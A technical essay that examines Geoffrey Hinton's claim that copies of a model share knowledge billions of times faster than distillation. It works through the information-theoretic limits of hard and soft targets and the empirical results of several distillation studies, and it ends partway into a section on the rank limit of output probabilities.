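# Bits per Example: Comparing Distillation with Gradient Averaging Between Copies of a Model

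## The argument and the ideas it needs

Distillation and gradient averaging are two ways to transfer what one neural network has learned to another. In distillation, a second network trains to imitate the first one's answers. In gradient averaging, identical networks train on different data and average the adjustments they compute from it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, roughly estimates that distillation transfers a few bits per word, while gradient averaging transfers about as many bits as the network has adjustable numbers. Networks with a trillion adjustable numbers therefore exchange about a trillion bits each time they share adjustments.

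This estimate matters a good deal. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that his view of digital intelligence changed in early 2023. He came to see it as a better form of intelligence than ours, and as an existential threat, because copies of a model can share what they learn.

### Networks, weights and copies

A neural network is made of many simple units that each add up signals from other units and pass on a result. A weight is a number that sets how much one unit's signal counts for another, and whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights. Hinton likes to describe weights as votes. In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, one unit gives another 2.4 votes for turning on, then 2.5 after a little learning.

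A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is the set of V tokens the model can output. At each position in a text, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. Each position is one training example, with the text so far as the question and the token that actually follows as the answer.

In each step of training, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the training program measures how wrong they were. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number measures how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. The program uses these numbers to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A model with a trillion weights has a gradient with a trillion entries, whether the batch held one example or a million.

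Copies are running instances of a model with the same architecture and starting weights. Matching entries in their gradients refer to the same weight, so the copies can average their gradients entry by entry and all apply the same change. For example, if one copy computes an increase of 0.3 for a weight and another computes a decrease of 0.1, both raise it by 0.1. The copies remain identical, so they can do this again at the next step. In weight averaging, a looser arrangement, the copies train separately for many steps before averaging their weights or weight changes.

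Distillation needs no such match, so the teacher and student models can differ in size and design. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's answers. Lecture slides from the University of Colorado describe the aim as bringing the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and cite a 2015 paper by Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. The teacher can supply either a single token as the right answer (a hard target) or its probabilities for the whole vocabulary (a soft target). The figure of "a few bits per word" applies to hard targets.

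### Bits and surprise

A bit is a unit of surprise. A fair coin has two equally likely results, and finding out which one came up is worth one bit. A fair die has six, so a roll is worth more: log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In general an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy of a source is the average of that quantity over all its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

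H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

Entropy is lower when outcomes are more predictable. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because most tosses give the expected result.

Text behaves like a heavily loaded die with V faces. Hinton's example for Bartlett was "fish and chips": a listener who hears "fish and" learns very little from "chips" and a lot more from "cucumber". Suppose the listener gave "chips" a probability of 0.9 and "cucumber" a probability of 0.001. Then "chips" carries 0.15 bits and "cucumber" about 10 bits. The number of bits depends on what the receiver already expected as well as on the word, so the same sentence or gradient can carry different amounts of information to two different students.

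### The argument in steps

Hinton set out the reasoning in a lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarizes in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Much of the wording also appears in the undated abstract for his MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* The version below adds figures from his interviews, and the numbering is not his.

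1. The connection strengths in a brain are useful only in that brain. The same holds for an artificial network that learns on analog hardware and exploits the peculiarities of its own components.
2. Such systems cannot hand over their weights, so a learner has to imitate the teacher's outputs.
3. Imitation is slow, because each output carries few bits.
4. Digital hardware can run exactly the same weights on many machines. Copies can therefore train on different data and average what they learned, and each exchange moves something like one bit per weight.
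5. So digital systems pool knowledge far faster than brains can.

Premise 1 rests on the idea of mortal computation, a term that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) credits to a 2022 paper by Hinton. He wrote there that when a computation's learned values suit only one piece of hardware, "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because its instructions refer to a published standard that a whole class of chips implements, so it can run on any chip in the class. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* finds no positive definition of mortal computation so far and defines it as any computation that is not immortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes it more loosely, saying that the software cannot be separated from the physical material that runs it, and that when the material fails, the knowledge is lost too, including its quirks.

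The main reason to build such a machine is to save energy. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), a chip that computes with its own physics uses far less power than a digital simulation of the same process, but no two chips are quite alike. A learning algorithm can work around the irregularities of the chip it runs on. Because the weights it learns are suited to that chip, they would not work properly on another. *Mortal Computation* goes as far as arguing that artificial general intelligence may need this approach.

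Premise 1 is hard to dispute when applied to people. Hinton told Bartlett that a complete list of the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain would be no use to him, because Hinton's neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. The two brains' connection strengths can't be averaged, because averaging requires each entry in one list to correspond to an entry in the other.

Premises 1 and 2 do not fully support premise 3. They imply that brains have to teach by imitation, but not that imitation has to be as slow as human speech. Digital models can imitate each other too. A digital teacher can answer millions of questions, and it can supply soft targets, which a human teacher cannot. A comparison between two people talking and a thousand model copies on a fast network varies both the method and the medium, but distillation and averaging differ only in method.

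Hinton's second argument for digital superiority, which the abstracts place beside the first, is that digital machines can use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. He holds that it scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. In the MIT abstract, he presented sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, which the host posted in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, sharing is "one reason" among others. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a better learning procedure could account for part of the gap between chatbots and people.

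### Where the figures come from

The Cambridge and MIT abstracts contain no bit counts, only descriptions of education as "slow and painful" and of copies sharing "very efficiently". Hinton gave the numbers in interviews, most fully to Mitchell in *Five Decades of Neural Networks with Geoffrey Hinton*, released on 22 February 2026. He said there that copies with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits "per episode of sharing", while a speaker passes on maybe 100 bits per sentence, or ten bits per second with luck. He concluded that the copies are "billions of times better than us at sharing". He gave the same figure of a trillion bits for a trillion connections in an undated excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast, included in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

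| Date | Source | Between people | Between copies | Advantage of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2 June 2025 | University of Bristol | no figure | no figure | millions of times |
| 16 June 2025 | The Singju Post | about 100 bits a sentence, 10 bits a second at best | trillions of bits a second | billions of times |
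| 22 February 2026 | Mitchell | about 100 bits a sentence, 10 bits a second at best | about a trillion bits per episode, for a trillion weights | billions of times |
| Undated | CEOInterviews | no figure | about a trillion bits per exchange, for a trillion connections | no figure |
| Undated | Hinton (MIT abstract) | no figure | no figure | no figure |

These are round numbers from conversation, and it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a paper, but they do not quite agree. "Trillions of bits a second" is a speed and "a trillion bits per episode" is an amount, so for a model with a trillion weights they match only if the copies share about once a second or more often. A trillion divided by a hundred is ten billion, which fits "billions of times". The "millions" in the Bristol abstract, posted two weeks before the Bartlett interview came out, is smaller by a factor of about a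 thousand. Hinton also varies what the copies average: gradients with Mitchell, weight changes in the Cambridge and MIT abstracts, and the weights themselves with Bartlett. All of these have one number per weight, so the choice does not change the trillion figure, though it does affect how often the copies need to share.

The trillion figure also depends on an unstated assumption that each weight accounts for about one bit. Computers normally use more than one bit to store a weight or a gradient entry, so the figure is, if anything, too low as a count of the bits sent between machines.

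The source for the phrase "a few bits per word", as applied to imitation, is weak. The phrase appears in *Hinton*, a viewer's notes on an undated lecture, and may be the viewer's paraphrase. But the figure in the interviews is similar, since a hundred bits over a sentence of 15 to 20 words is five to seven bits per word.

Hinton offers the hundred bits as a rough estimate and does not state a formula in the interview passages where he gives these figures. The general bound behind such an estimate is that one token from a vocabulary of size V can carry at most log₂ V bits on average, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. His five to seven bits per word are well below that because real sentences are partly predictable.

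### Whether the two numbers compare

Hinton's hundred bits for a sentence and the trillion bits for an exchange between copies may be different kinds of quantity. The number of bits in a message can mean at least three things. The payload is the number of bits actually sent, whether or not they tell the receiver anything. The ceiling is the largest number of bits the message could carry. The new information is the part the receiver could not have predicted. An ordinary sentence of 120 characters takes up 960 bits as a plain text file, so Hinton's hundred bits cannot be its payload. They look like an estimate of what the sentence tells somebody. The trillion comes from counting weights, which makes it a rough payload or perhaps a ceiling. The count doesn't show how many of those bits a copy could have guessed from its own data, and copies that start from the same weights and read similar text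 might guess a fair amount.

Hinton's two figures use different units, since one is per sentence and the other is per episode of sharing. Before an episode, each copy may have worked through a single sentence or many thousands, and the gradient has a trillion entries in either case. Calculating bits per training example requires dividing the trillion by the number of examples behind it, which Hinton's figures do not include. Dividing by time instead would make the comparison depend on how fast network cables carry data and how fast people speak.

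It is also unclear whether the two channels do the same job. A sentence usually conveys something the speaker chose for the listener, while an averaged update blends small changes from whatever data the copies happened to process. Knowledge gained may not rise in proportion to bits sent. By Hinton's own figures, the sharing advantage is in the billions, but chatbots end up with thousands of times more knowledge than a person. Part of this gap arises because people also learn from their own experience and a model's weights can hold only so much. A fair test would fix one task, give a student a teacher's answers and give a copy the other copies' updates, and compare how much each improves per example.

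Hinton told Mitchell that sharing will matter more as AI agents begin to act in the real world. A single fast machine can process text or images quickly, so copies are partly a convenience for that kind of data. But nobody can speed up a conversation with a person who takes a while to reply, so the only way to gather more of that experience in a day is to run more copies and pool what they learn. If he is right, how much averaging helps depends on where the training examples come from and can't be determined just by counting weights.

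## What one answer from a teacher can carry

A hard target is one of V possible outputs, so the most information it can carry to the student depends on V.

### The ceiling

One yes-or-no answer separates two possibilities, two answers separate four, and *b* answers separate 2ᵇ. Naming one item out of V therefore takes about log₂ V yes-or-no answers, or bits. That is about 10 bits for an image classifier with 1,000 categories. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000, it is about 15 bits per token, and quadrupling the vocabulary to 128,000 adds only two more.

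So log₂ V bits are enough to send any answer. The entropy formula shows that answers can't average more than that. The curve of a logarithm bends downward, so the average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (a rule known as Jensen's inequality). Applied to the quantity 1/*p*, this gives:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*) ≤ log₂ Σ *p* · (1/*p*) = log₂ V

Each of the V terms *p* · (1/*p*) equals 1. The two sides are equal only when all V outputs are equally likely.

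The limit applies to the average, so a single answer can exceed it. A token the student gave a one-in-a-million chance carries 20 bits, but such tokens must be rare if the student's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A student whose predictions are badly wrong could average more than 17 bits of surprise per token, but the excess would come from its mistakes, since a 17-bit number is enough to identify any token.

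Hinton made a related comparison in a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post. A network can learn which of a thousand categories is right, or it can guess and learn only whether the guess was right, which he said is "much less information". A verdict of right or wrong has V = 2, so it carries at most 1 bit, compared with 10 for the label. If an untrained network guesses correctly once in a thousand tries, the verdict is nearly always "wrong" and carries an average of 0.011 bits, almost 900 times less than the label.

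### What the student already expected

An answer reaches the ceiling only if the student cannot predict any of it. A trained student can usually predict some of it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one to which it gave 0.99 carries about 0.01 bits. The same teacher's answers therefore carry less information as the student improves.

Even the surprise overstates what the student learns about the teacher. The full chain is:

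I(teacher; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X) ≤ log₂ V

Here X is the input and Y is the teacher's answer. The vertical bar means "given", so the student already has the input when the answer arrives. H(Y | X) is the student's uncertainty about the answer, measured as the surprise it should expect on average. "Teacher" stands for whatever the student doesn't yet know about the teacher, such as which probabilities it gives to which answers. I(teacher; Y | X) is the mutual information, the average amount by which the answer reduces that ignorance. The first inequality follows from the definition of mutual information:

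I(teacher; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, teacher)

The last term is how surprising the answer would still be, on average, to someone who knew the teacher completely. It is zero if the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, because they usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they assign.

Suppose a student model receives a teacher model's completion of "In the morning I drink" and assigns equal probability to two kinds of teacher. One answers "tea" nine times in ten and "coffee" otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The student assigns each word probability 1/2, so the answer carries 1 bit of surprise. If the kind of teacher were known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the answer provides 0.53 bits about the teacher and the rest is chance. A second answer to the same prompt adds another 0.21 bits on average.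 The total never exceeds 1 bit, however many answers the student receives, because there are only two kinds of teacher to distinguish. If the teacher were known from the start to pick "tea" exactly half the time, each answer would still carry 1 bit of surprise but provide no information about the teacher.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much this randomness limits a student that has to learn all of a teacher's probabilities. Their student is a table with one row for each of S inputs and one column for each of A answers, and it is trained on *n* sampled answers. They measure error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over inputs. For the hardest teachers, the best possible student's error shrinks in proportion to √(SA/*n*), so halving the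 error takes four times as many answers. With a single input and 1,000 possible answers, getting the error down to 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 sampled answers. The error can fall faster, in proportion to 1/*n*, for teachers that nearly always give the same answer.

Modeling a student as a table is pessimistic, because a table treats every input as unrelated to every other, while a neural network can use what it learned from one question on the next. Generalizing reduces the number of bits the student needs, since it starts with fewer possible teachers to distinguish between, but it doesn't raise the limit on bits per answer.

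### From one token to a sentence

So far an example has meant one input with one answer, such as an image with its label or a text with its next token. A dataset for distilling a language model often pairs a prompt with a whole reply, and that pair is naturally called an example too. A reply of T tokens can carry at most T log₂ V bits, because the uncertainty about the whole reply is the sum of the uncertainties about its tokens, each given the ones before it. The reply's length needs no separate count if the vocabulary includes an end marker. For a reply of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the maximum is about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. This maximum is 500 times higher per example if an example is the whole reply rather than a single token.

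A teacher asked why bread rises might answer, "Yeast feeds on the sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which makes the bread rise." If each of the 18 words and two punctuation marks counts as one token, the answer is 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the whole answer can carry at most about 340 bits.

The sentence would be much less surprising than that to a good language model. Cross-entropy loss, the error that training on text reduces, is the usual measure of a model's average surprise. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent tasks, since a model that predicts the next token well needs few bits to record which token came. Pachocki prefers to express the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 8, or 3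 bits per token, means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Three bits is a reasonable working figure for a strong model on ordinary prose, though the real number depends on the text and on how the vocabulary divides it. At that rate the sentence about bread carries 60 bits, and a range of two to four bits per token gives 40 to 80.

These figures should keep falling. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's loss over time, in reply to Pachocki's figures for OpenAI, and loss has fallen at both companies. Both curves are for models that have only been pretrained, so they don't measure a student's loss on a particular teacher's replies. That loss is probably falling too, since a student that predicts text better has less left to learn from each token.

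Hinton's 100 bits for a sentence come to 5 bits per token here, which corresponds to a perplexity of 32. The figure in a lecture at Queen's University, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), is about 6 bits per word, or 108 bits for these 18 words. In an undated talk quoted in a page of personal notes, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said a sentence has "a few hundred bits of information at most". This larger number doesn't necessarily contradict the others, since "at most" suggests a ceiling, and 340 bits is a few hundred.

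| How to count the sentence about bread | Bits per token | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text file, 95 characters of 8 bits each | 38 | 760 |
| Ceiling, vocabulary of 128,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Hinton's estimate for a sentence | 5 | 100 |
| Language model with a perplexity of 8 | 3 | 60 |

The gap between 60 and 100 could arise because a sentence without context is harder to predict than one in the middle of a page. A human listener may also be worse at guessing than a language model. In any case, a difference of less than a factor of two doesn't affect a claim about billions.

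More importantly, most of these bits have little to do with bread. Suppose the student could predict everything in the sentence except which gas yeast gives off, and gave equal probability to four gases. The words "carbon dioxide" would then carry 2 bits. Nearly all the other bits come from wording, because on another run the teacher might open with "Bread rises because" instead. Yet those 2 bits may be more useful to the student than the other 58, because they can also change its answers about beer and champagne.

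### Assumptions behind the ceiling

The limit of log₂ V bits per answer applies when the student gets one sampled answer to each input and no probabilities. Repeating a question *k* times raises the limit to *k* log₂ V, but later answers tend to add less information. Soft targets aren't subject to the log₂ V limit, but whether probabilities are available depends on the teacher's owner. Zhao and Zhu noted in 2023 that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only text, while an older one for GPT-3 also gave the log-probability of each token it produced.

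Reaching the ceiling also requires a student to learn everything each answer offers. Real training falls short of this because each batch changes the weights only slightly, and later batches can partly undo the change. Hinton gave Tyson a reason to think that people and models differ here. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but only two or three billion seconds of life, so it has to learn as much as possible from each experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. If he is right, language models can perform well even if they waste much of what each answer offers. Actual learning may therefore be well below the ceiling, but the ceiling is still a valid upper limit.

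The formula assumes that both sides already have the inputs X and that the student can learn nothing about the teacher from them. This is true if the inputs come from a random source unrelated to the teacher's knowledge, but not if the teacher picks them.

Suppose a teacher sorts the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024 into small and large. The student knows that there is a cutoff, meaning a largest small number, but considers all 1,024 cutoffs equally likely. Finding the right one takes 10 bits, and each answer of "small" or "large" has a ceiling of 1 bit. How many answers the student needs depends on who asks the questions:

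- If the student does, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time. It finishes in ten questions, as fast as the ceiling allows.
- If the questions come at random, it needs about 1,500 on average. It has to come across both the cutoff and the next number up, and by then it can already predict most of the answers.
- If the teacher does, two are enough: 700 is small and 701 is large.

In the last case, two answers with a ceiling of 1 bit each delivered 10 bits. A student that expects the teacher to be helpful could have worked out the cutoff from the questions alone, since there is no other reason to ask about 700 and 701. A student that assumes the questions are random gets the 10 bits from the answers. It gave that pair of answers a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the teacher chose the only pair of neighboring numbers for which those answers are correct.

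The general formula has a separate term for the inputs:

I(teacher; X, Y) = I(teacher; X) + I(teacher; Y | X)

The new term, I(teacher; X), is the information that the choice of input gives about the teacher. It is zero for random inputs and can be as large as log₂ M bits when the teacher picks one of M possible inputs. When the student asks the questions, its choices add nothing to this term because they depend only on information it already has. Those choices can only bring the information in the answers closer to its maximum, as halving the range does. Zhao and Zhu's error rates apply to random inputs, so a well-chosen set of examples could beat them.

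The student can also learn from the inputs themselves, independently of the teacher. An uncompressed color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, while its label carries at most 10. A student that has never seen the image may learn a good deal about what the world looks like from the pixels alone. If an experiment compared a student given new images with labels to one given only labels for images it had already seen, it would overstate how much the first student learned from the teacher.

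For language models, the number of bits to count depends on who writes the prompts. Developers who distill a closed model through its public interface often write their own, in which case a reply of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V carries at most T log₂ V bits. If the teacher writes the questions as well as the answers, the questions count too. At 17 bits per token, a 50-token question raises the ceiling by up to 850 bits.

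## What full output probabilities add

A soft target gives the teacher's probability for each of the V possible outputs. Because the probabilities sum to 1, only V − 1 of them are free. The limit of log₂ V bits applies to labels, which pick one output out of V, so it doesn't apply to soft targets. For an image classifier with 1,000 categories, a label takes about 10 bits, while 999 probabilities at 16 bits each take about 16,000.

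Those figures are payloads, and the new information can be far smaller. In the earlier example of a teacher that favors either "tea" or "coffee", one sampled answer provided 0.53 bits about which kind it was. A soft target gives the teacher's exact probabilities, so a single one provides the full bit the student had to learn.

### How a student learns from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard recipe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For one training example, it works like this:

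1. The teacher gives each output *i* a logit *vᵢ*, which can be any number, positive or negative.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: *pᵢ* = exp(*vᵢ*/T) / Σⱼ exp(*vⱼ*/T). T is the temperature, which is normally 1.
3. The student processes the same input and turns its own logits *zᵢ* into probabilities *qᵢ* in the same way, at the same temperature.
4. The training program computes the cross-entropy, C = −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.
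5. The gradient for each of the student's logits is (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/T, and backpropagation turns these into a gradient for the weights.

Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good classifier will almost never label it a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to label it a carrot. If the teacher's logits were 10, 4 and −2, the probabilities would be:

| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
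|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A higher temperature makes the loss depend more on the unlikely outputs. It doesn't add information, because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the logits from any row, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a student could be wrong about the carrot by a factor of ten and the loss would hardly change. At very high temperatures, the gradient is roughly proportional to *zᵢ* − *vᵢ* (provided both sets of logits average zero), so training pushes the student to match the teacher's logits and gives every output equal weight.

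It isn't obvious that the student should match the teacher's very negative logits. Ordinary training barely constrains them, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also contain useful knowledge. Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Students with at least 300 units in each of their two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a student with little capacity is better off ignoring the least likely outputs.

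When the true labels are available, the recipe adds a second loss term for them, computed at a temperature of 1 and usually given a much lower weight. The soft-target term's gradients shrink as 1/T², so the recipe multiplies that term by T² to keep the balance between the two terms from depending on the temperature.

A hard target fits the same formula, with *p* = 1 for the label and 0 for everything else. If the teacher draws the label at random from its probabilities, the average gradient over many draws at a temperature of 1 is *qᵢ* − *pᵢ*, the same as the soft-target gradient. Training on one soft target is therefore equivalent to drawing endless labels from the teacher for the same input and averaging their gradients.

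### The early evidence

Hinton's figure of a few bits per word doesn't account for soft targets. He and his coauthors had already written in 2015 that soft targets can carry helpful information that a single hard target cannot.

The first experiments in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained only on the labels, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels. The small one had not, so the soft targets must have passed on some of what the large network had learned from those images. The comparison favors soft targets a little, though, because the small network trained only on labels had no protection against overfitting,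 and a simpler way to prevent overfitting might have closed part of the gap.

In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", which was far too strong. After the researchers corrected it, the student made 109 errors and recognized 98.6% of the threes. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the correction that worked best on the test set. Still, adjusting one number can't teach a network what a 3 looks like, so the student had to learn that from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. For example, the teacher might give one 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse.

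The largest experiment used a speech model with 85 million weights, which assigned short slices of audio to 14,000 classes of sound. It was right 58.9% of the time after training on about 700 million examples. With only 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% on hard targets, which were the dataset's own labels, and 57.0% on soft targets from a model that had trained on all the data. The soft targets therefore recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. The experiment shows that soft targets can transfer much of what a teacher learned from 700 million examples using about 20 million, but not how much worse the student would have done with the same teacher's single best guesses.

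Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, ran a stricter version of the missing-digit test. They removed the real similarities between examples that the student could use in the MNIST experiment. They did this by training a classifier based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to memorize 6,000 strings of random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A student then trained on the teacher's soft targets for 80% of the strings. It classified 65% of the remaining strings correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. Nothing about those strings could be worked out from the others, so the student must have learned something about the teacher's internal function. Both models started from pretrained GPT-2, which may have helped.

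Their simpler models show how the information grows with the number of classes. In the simplest, a teacher with *c* classes and *d* input features has *c* × *d* weights. The number of examples a student needs per weight to identify the teacher falls in proportion to 1/*c*, as expected if each soft target supplies about *c* useful numbers. The student therefore needs roughly *d* examples, whether there are 10 classes or 50, and the V − 1 free numbers carry useful information in this setting. The number of random labels a model can memorize per weight falls only as 1/log *c*, because storing a label takes about log *c* bits.

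### How many examples soft targets save

Zhao and Zhu also proved how fast their student, with S inputs and A answers, can learn if the teacher reveals more than sampled answers. The table below gives their worst-case rates for *n* examples, with a calculation for 100 inputs and 1,000 possible answers that leaves out constant factors and allows 16 bits per probability.

| What the student gets with each input | Error shrinks as | Examples for an error of 0.1 | Bits sent |
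|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | √(SA/*n*) | 10 million | 100 million |
| One sampled answer and its probability | SA/*n* | 1 million | 26 million |
| The probabilities of all A answers | S/*n* | 1,000 | 16 million |

With sampled answers alone, the student must estimate probabilities from how often each answer comes up, and the error in these estimates falls only with the square root of the number of draws. If each sampled answer comes with its probability, the student knows that probability exactly after seeing the answer once. With full soft targets, the student needs to see each input only once, and all its remaining errors are on inputs it never saw.

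In this example, soft targets need 10,000 times fewer examples than hard targets but only about six times fewer bits. A claim that soft targets are thousands of times more informative could be right per example but badly wrong per bit. The gap in bits widens when the student has to be more accurate. For an error of 0.01, hard targets take 10 billion bits and soft targets take 160 million. Many of those soft targets are repeats, since there are only 100 inputs, and sending one soft target per input would take 1.6 million bits.

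In the middle option, weighting each sampled answer's loss by the teacher's probability favors likely answers twice, because they are sampled more often and each sample also gets more weight. Zhao and Zhu prove that the student ends up with probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the student settles near 0.94 and 0.06, no matter how much data it gets. Matching the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem.

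These are worst cases for a student that can't generalize, so a neural network should gain less from soft targets. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) trained a language model on its own answers and found a useful gain, though far less than a factor of a thousand. Using the teacher's full probabilities instead of only the probability of each sampled token raised one score from 82.1 to 84.1 and another from 57.3 to 60.0.

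The advantage also depends on how much data the student has. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) measured the information in a set of labels by counting how many statements it supports of the form "this image is more like that one than the other". By this measure, soft labels are much better when there are few examples per class, but soft and hard labels scale similarly when there are many. They concluded that hard labels make sense for very large datasets, particularly since soft labels from human annotators cost more to collect.

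### How many of the probabilities matter

Full soft targets take a lot of storage because language models have large vocabularies. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimated that storing them for a trillion tokens of training text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. That comes to 128,000 bytes per position, or one byte for each token in the vocabulary.

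They found that a student needs a tiny fraction of this. At each position, their program draws 50 tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities and stores how often each came up. Likely tokens repeat, so the 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens. The student uses the frequencies as its soft target, so a token that came up 20 times gets a probability of 0.4. Each stored token takes 24 bits, 17 to identify it in a vocabulary of 100,000 and 7 for the count.

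The next table gives results for a student with 300 million weights and a teacher with 3 billion, after training on 10 billion tokens. The bit counts are storage sizes, assuming one byte per probability for the full soft target.

| Training target | Different tokens per position | Bits per position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token in the text, no teacher | 1 | 17 | 2.81 |
| Sampled from the teacher | 2.4 | 58 | 2.77 |
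| Sampled from the teacher | 5.0 | 120 | 2.75 |
| Sampled from the teacher | 12.1 | 290 | 2.75 |
| Sampled from the teacher | 57.0 | 1,370 | 2.74 |
| All of the teacher's probabilities | 100,000 | 800,000 | 2.75 |

About 290 bits did as well as 800,000, and even 120 bits gave the same loss. The methods also match closely on how often the teacher would accept the student's proposed tokens as its own. The rate was 59.95% without distillation, 61.85% with 12 sampled tokens and 62.02% with full probabilities.

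This method amounts to sending many hard targets for one context. Fifty sampled answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 50 × 16.6 = 830 bits, and storing counts instead of the order of the draws reduces this to about 290 bits. The logarithmic limit is therefore less of an obstacle than it looked, because a teacher restricted to hard targets can approach the effect of a soft target by answering the same question a few dozen times, if that many queries are practical.

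The total benefit of distillation in this experiment was small. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the drop from 2.81 to 2.75 is about 0.09 bits per token. With ten times as much training text, the loss was 2.48 with or without a teacher, although the distilled students still scored higher on a set of language tasks (46.2 against 45.0). This fits what Sucholutsky and colleagues predicted for large datasets. A larger student, with 3 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight teacher, still had a slightly lower loss after 100 billion tokens. Its loss was 2.35 with sampled tokens and 2.34 with full probabilities, against 2.37 without a teacher.

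Which probabilities the student gets matters as much as how many. The more obvious way to save space is to keep only the *k* most likely tokens (top-*k*). When Anshumann and colleagues kept the top 12, the loss was 2.87, worse than with no teacher, because the student learns to treat every missing token as impossible. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the program discards the rest, the student moves toward 0.625 and 0.375. Random draws don't have this bias, since every token has a chance of appearing in proportion to its probability. For one large batch, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was within 4 degrees of the full soft-target gradient, while the top-12 gradient was 58 degrees off.

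Others have had the same trouble with larger values of *k*. In early runs for *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026), none of the top-*k* settings from 128 to 1,024 trained reliably, while full probabilities did. Behrens and Zdeborová found that setting the smallest soft-target entries to zero made their students worse at recovering memorized items. But *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists several studies in which cutting off the tail did no harm or even helped.

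Khanbayov and Kurban examine a different version of top-*k*, in which both models rescale their probabilities over the tokens kept. The student then learns nothing about the total probability of the other tokens, rather than learning that they are impossible. In their example with twelve tokens, a student matches the teacher perfectly on the four kept but gives the other eight a total probability of 0.60 instead of 0.20, and the loss is still zero. In practice, the damage was moderate. A student of an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached a perplexity of 12.15 with the top 256 tokens and 11.66 with the full distribution. With the top 1,024 tokens, students of two Qwen3 models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) did slightly better than with full probabilities. The choice of teacher and student mattered more than the choice of *k*.

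### The rank limit

Even the full list of probabilities contains far fewer than V − 1 independent numbers when it comes from a language model. The model's last layer computes all the logits from a single hidden vector, a list of *d* numbers that summarizes the text so far:

*z* = U*g* + *b*

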